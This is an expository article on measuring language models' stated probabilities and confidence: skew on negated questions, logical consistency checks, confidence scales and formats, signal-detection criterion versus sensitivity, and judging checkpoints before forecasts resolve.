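In one run, GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and a 20% chance of not passing, so the skew was 72 − (100 − 20) = −8. The model's average skew over all the scenarios was +10.0. Fourteen of the 16 models had a positive average, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a negative one.

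Skew is the sum of a model's probabilities for success and failure, minus 100. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive skew optimism, but a model that adds 5 points to whichever outcome the question names would have a skew of +10 without any preference for good news. An extremely optimistic model can also have a skew of zero, if it gives success 90% and failure 10% in every scenario. In a smaller pilot, GPT-5.4 gave success 54.2% on average and failure 55.5%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 49.8% and 56.4%. Both count as optimistic, although they rated failure more likely than success. Their positive skew looks more like habitual agreement, the response style that inflates "yes" answers in questionnaires.

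The skew does put a floor under a model's error. Let a be the stated probability of success, let b be one minus the stated probability of failure, and let m be their average. Both a and b are forecasts of success, and for either outcome y

½[(a − y)² + (b − y)²] = (m − y)² + (a − b)²/4

The last term is avoidable error, because an evaluator can remove it by averaging the two forecasts. GPT-5.4-mini had an average skew of 13.1 points, so at least 0.131²/4, or 0.004, of its Brier score would be avoidable regardless of the outcomes. That is small compared with the differences in earlier sections. Most of a forecast's error is in the other term, which can't be calculated without outcomes.

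### Base and chat versions

Cho and Koshiyama also compared eleven pre-trained models with their chat versions, which had been through post-training. These are the nine pairs from the two largest families:

| Model | Skew before post-training | Skew after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
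| Qwen3 14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |

All five Qwen pairs shifted down and all four Llama pairs shifted up. Models in a family share much of their post-training, so the nine pairs are closer to two independent observations. They still show that post-training can push the same measure in opposite directions.

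A downward shift is not always an improvement. Qwen3 14B's skew ended near zero, but Qwen3 4B's started near zero and moved away. Hedging can also shrink the skew, because halving every answer's distance from 50 halves the skew. An average skew near zero can also come from scenarios at +20 and −20 that cancel out. An evaluator should therefore also report the average squared skew and the spread of the answers.

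The software could read only 58% to 63% of the replies from the two Llama 3.1 base models because the rest weren't in the required format. If it read 60% of the 8B model's replies, the unreadable ones would need an average skew of about +52 to cancel the reported shift, which is hard to believe. Another pair, Mistral Small 24B, shifted from +8.0 to +5.2, but only 10.6% of the base model's replies were readable. An average skew of +4.9 in the rest would erase that shift, so this pair provides almost no evidence of a change.

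### Logical rules for forecasts

Negating a question is only one way to catch a contradiction. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten logical rules. One is that the chance of A times the chance of B given A must equal the chance of both A and B.

They measure a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Suppose a model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election. A trader who sells a one-dollar contract on each party at those prices collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. The actual metric uses a market whose prices move as people trade. For an event with forecast p, whose negation has forecast n, it gives

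violation = −2 log[√(p(1 − n)) + √((1 − p)n)]

A negation check tests whether the forecasts for an event and its negation add up to 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give a violation of 0.01, the threshold for failing the check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 are also off by 0.1, but their violation is 0.057 because errors near 0 or 1 count for more. OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from forecasting sites.

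Those questions had resolved, as had a second set written from news articles, so Paleka and colleagues could test whether less consistent models also had worse Brier scores. A positive correlation means that they did:

| Rule | Forecasting sites | News articles | Does always answering 50% pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| A, then B given A | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
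| A, then B, then C | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| All ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 | No |

Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who always answers 50% passes several checks. Substituting 0.5 into all ten rules shows that it satisfies seven, including negation, so the negation check alone would not detect a model that had collapsed to 50%. The three rules it breaks had the three highest correlations on the news questions, so an evaluator worried about confidence collapse should include them.

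These correlations compare different models, and better models tend to be better at many things. The models' error rates on the MMLU exam questions also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets. When the researchers adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy a rule, the forecasts became more consistent on that rule but not reliably more accurate. A checkpoint that has become more consistent may likewise have gained no knowledge, especially if its training rewarded consistency.

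### Changing the scale, the format or the base rate

You can see that a checkpoint has become more confident without knowing any outcomes, but you need outcomes to judge whether the change is good. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that instruction tuning raised a Llama model's average stated confidence on easy science questions from 49.2% to 90.4%, while its accuracy stayed at 82.2%. Even so, the gap between average confidence and accuracy shrank from 33 points to 8, because the base model had been so underconfident.

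The variety of the numbers is also easy to measure. The six models that Dai and Wang tested used only 15 to 28 of the 101 values on a scale of 0 to 100. So little variety is a warning sign of confidence collapse, but it doesn't prove the numbers are useless. GPT-5.2's three most common values made up 85% of its replies, but its confidence still had an AUROC of 0.88.

Changing the confidence scale tests more directly whether a model picks numbers out of habit. When Dai and Wang asked models to rate their confidence from 3 to 38, at least 58% of each model's replies were multiples of five, although these make up only 7 of the 36 allowed numbers. Up to 21% of a model's replies fell well outside the range. A habit of using familiar numbers explains these replies better than any judgment about the questions.

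A model can also express contradictory levels of confidence in different formats. Ghosh and colleagues measured the confidence of five Qwen2.5 models in three formats (a percentage, a verbal label, and a choice to answer or pass). The scores barely correlated across formats, at −0.07 to 0.25, and the models often passed after stating a confidence of 90% or more. Passing contradicted that confidence because a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one −2 and a pass 0, so answering had a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right was above two thirds.

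A low correlation between two scores also limits how well both can track the true chance of being right. The percentages and the verbal labels had a correlation of 0.13, so they can't both have a correlation above 0.75 with that chance. One of them might still be excellent, but we can't tell which from the correlation. The audit also doesn't show that training caused the mismatch. Ghosh and colleagues planned to compare the 7-billion-parameter base model with its instruction-tuned version, but dropped the comparison because the base model used essentially two of the five labels.

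Another check states a base rate in the prompt and then changes it. Suppose a model must judge whether a text is AI-written, and the prompt first says that 20% of the texts are and then says 80%. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds for every text should rise by

log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8) = 2.77

so a text that had a 30% chance should now have about 87%. In experiments of this kind, *Represented but misread* (2026) found that base models shifted too little, while the post-trained versions of Gemma 3 4B and OLMo 2 shifted too much. The post-trained models also gave more extreme log-odds in general. Among texts of the same class, their log-odds had a standard deviation of 0.61 to 2.89, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 for the base models. Some of the stronger reaction to the base rate may therefore be a change of scale.

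### When stated confidence and sampling disagree

A model may state a confidence of 30% and then give the same answer in ten samples out of ten. Without an answer key, this could mean that the stated number leaves something out, or that the samples have collapsed. Ghosh and colleagues could check, because 842 of their test questions had an answer key and all three of the readings below. The stated confidence comes from the verbal labels, and the probe reads the network's internal activations:

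| | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Sampling agreement had twice the calibration error of stated confidence, but also twice the resolution and a better Brier score. Both measures came from the same models answering the same questions, so the samples contained information about correctness that the stated confidences lacked, and relabelling those confidences can't recover it.

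The low ECE of the stated confidence is also less impressive than it looks, because Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated the confidence separately for each combination of model and task. In nine of the ten combinations, the recalibrated confidence never rose above 0.50, and only 28% of the answers were right. Some of its resolution of 0.032 may also come from differences in accuracy between the combinations, in which case it separates individual questions even less well than that figure suggests.

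Counting the questions on which two confidence measures disagree can exaggerate hedging. With a cutoff of 0.5, 86 questions had low stated confidence and high agreement, and only 9 had the reverse. Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of this imbalance to the cutoff, which stated confidence rarely crossed. The average difference between the two measures was −0.006. Measures can also diverge because one reaches the end of its scale. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger instruction-tuned models often have token-based confidence near 1, which leaves little variation for stated confidence to match.

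### Willingness to claim confidence

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates how well an observer tells two cases apart from how readily the observer says "yes". It does need an answer key, but quiz questions and questions with computable answers provide one without any waiting. Let H be the share of right answers to which a model gives high confidence, let F be the same share for wrong answers, and let z be the inverse of the normal distribution function. Then

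sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A lower criterion means that a model gives high confidence more readily. Suppose an earlier checkpoint gives high confidence to 50% of its right answers and 16% of its wrong ones, and a later checkpoint gives it to 84% and 50%. Sensitivity is about 1.0 for both, but the criterion falls from +0.5 to −0.5. The later checkpoint gives high confidence more often, but its confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

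Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, showed that training can produce almost exactly this change. They tested models on whether a tool suits a situation, such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room, and used a rule to compute the correct answers. They pushed a model toward "yes" by adding a fixed direction to its internal activations, then trained the original model to imitate the altered copy. On four models, the criterion moved with no significant change in sensitivity. On other benchmarks, accuracy rose for models that had been too reluctant to act and fell for those that had been too ready. Accuracy can therefore improve just because a model's response style changed.

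A high criterion may reflect caution or a bias toward answering "No". To separate the two, Dong and colleagues also asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" favoured using it. If t is the true threshold and b is the bias toward "No", the measured criterion is t + b with the first wording and t − b with the second. Half their sum is t, and half their difference is b. Four of the 16 models were reluctant to use the tool mainly because of this bias, while the other 12 remained cautious after the correction. Reversing the question would also help with forecasting questions when a checkpoint starts to lean toward "No".

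*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) compared confidence in factual answers between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, using average token log-probability as the measure. Sensitivity, calculated to allow for unequal spreads, was 1.45 for the base model and 1.39 for the tuned one, while the criterion fell from −1.92 to −2.40. This suggests that tuning mostly changed how readily the model assigns high confidence to its answers. But the AUROC also fell, from 0.84 to 0.77, and the grading software had marked about 30% of the correct answers as wrong.

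A follow-up paper, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026), found that the grading software had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, largely because it failed on longer replies. After a partial correction, the AUROC was 0.85 for the base Llama and 0.83 for the tuned one, which fits the original interpretation better. An earlier finding, that less accurate models had more informative confidence, no longer held after the correction. Post-training often makes replies longer, so a grader that penalizes length can create a difference between checkpoints.

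The follow-up also rejects the popular measure meta-d′. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) defines it as the d′ expected from the confidence ratings alone if an ideal observer had produced them. Researchers divide it by the d′ of the original decision. A free-form answer involves no choice between two alternatives, so there is no separate d′ to divide by, and the ratio ends up near 1 by construction. Dai and Wang's preference for a scale of 0 to 20 is based on this measure, and both of their formulas compare confidence on right and wrong answers. Their result may therefore depend partly on where they set the thresholds.

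### From resolved questions to unresolved ones

Suppose a checkpoint assigns a probability of about 70% to yes on each of 100 questions. So far 40 have resolved, 28 of them yes. If we assume nothing about the other 60, the final number of yes answers could be anywhere from 28 to 88. If the 40 are a random sample, the underlying frequency of yes is probably between 56% and 84%. The narrower range depends entirely on assuming that the resolved questions resemble the rest.

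Questions that resolve early are rarely a random sample. Many, like the question about a civil war in Sudan before 2036, can resolve early only as "yes", which makes a checkpoint that favors "yes" look more accurate than it is. Selecting questions by their scheduled closing date avoids this.

A recalibration map can also fail when conditions change. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) asked a 2-billion-parameter model to identify food in photographs. On clear images, it was right 99% of the time but stated a confidence of about 0.9, so the fitted temperature doubled its log-odds and reduced the ECE from 0.090 to 0.002. In very dark images, accuracy fell to 22% while the stated confidence stayed at 0.87. The same map raised that confidence to 0.98 and the ECE from 0.650 to 0.756. Because the stated confidence hardly changed between the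 two conditions, checking it alone would not have revealed the problem.

The information in a model's confidence varies by subject as well. In Cacioli's follow-up, Gemma 2 9B's confidence removed 28% of the uncertainty about whether its answers were right on popular culture, but only 8% on science and technology. An evaluator who had correct answers only for popular culture would greatly overestimate how informative the model's confidence is on science and technology. Even a tilt can depend on the kind of question. In Cho and Koshiyama's experiments, the tilt disappeared when the scenario stated the probability, so resolved questions that supply a base rate could hide a tilt that appears when the model has to work out the base rate itself.

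Measuring response style takes the least extrapolation, because an evaluator can do it on the open questions themselves. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by or in 2028, and anyone can run them on two checkpoints today. A gain in knowledge has to be extrapolated from the resolved questions. One way to test that extrapolation is to fit the recalibration maps on questions that resolved within a month, then compare the checkpoints on questions that took a year. If the later checkpoint's advantage shrinks as the delay grows, there is little reason to expect it to last for a decade. If the advantage holds, that supports a claim about similar questions over similar periods.

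Suppose an earlier checkpoint gives a 40% chance that a fusion plant will sell electricity before 2040, and a 60% chance that none will. If the later checkpoint gives 20% and 60%, its answers no longer add up to 100%. Averaging the 20% with the 40% implied by the second answer gives 30%, so half of the apparent drop came from a tendency to give lower probabilities to whatever the question named. If the later checkpoint gives 20% and 80%, its answers are coherent, but it may have become more pessimistic about new technology in general. Technology questions that close within a year can test for that. If its forecasts are too low on those as well, and recalibration removes its advantage, the fall to 20% probably reflects the same pessimism. If it is better than the earlier checkpoint at separating events that happen from those that don't, the lower fusion forecast deserves more weight, to the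 extent that the evidence that settles one-year questions also bears on fusion in 2040.
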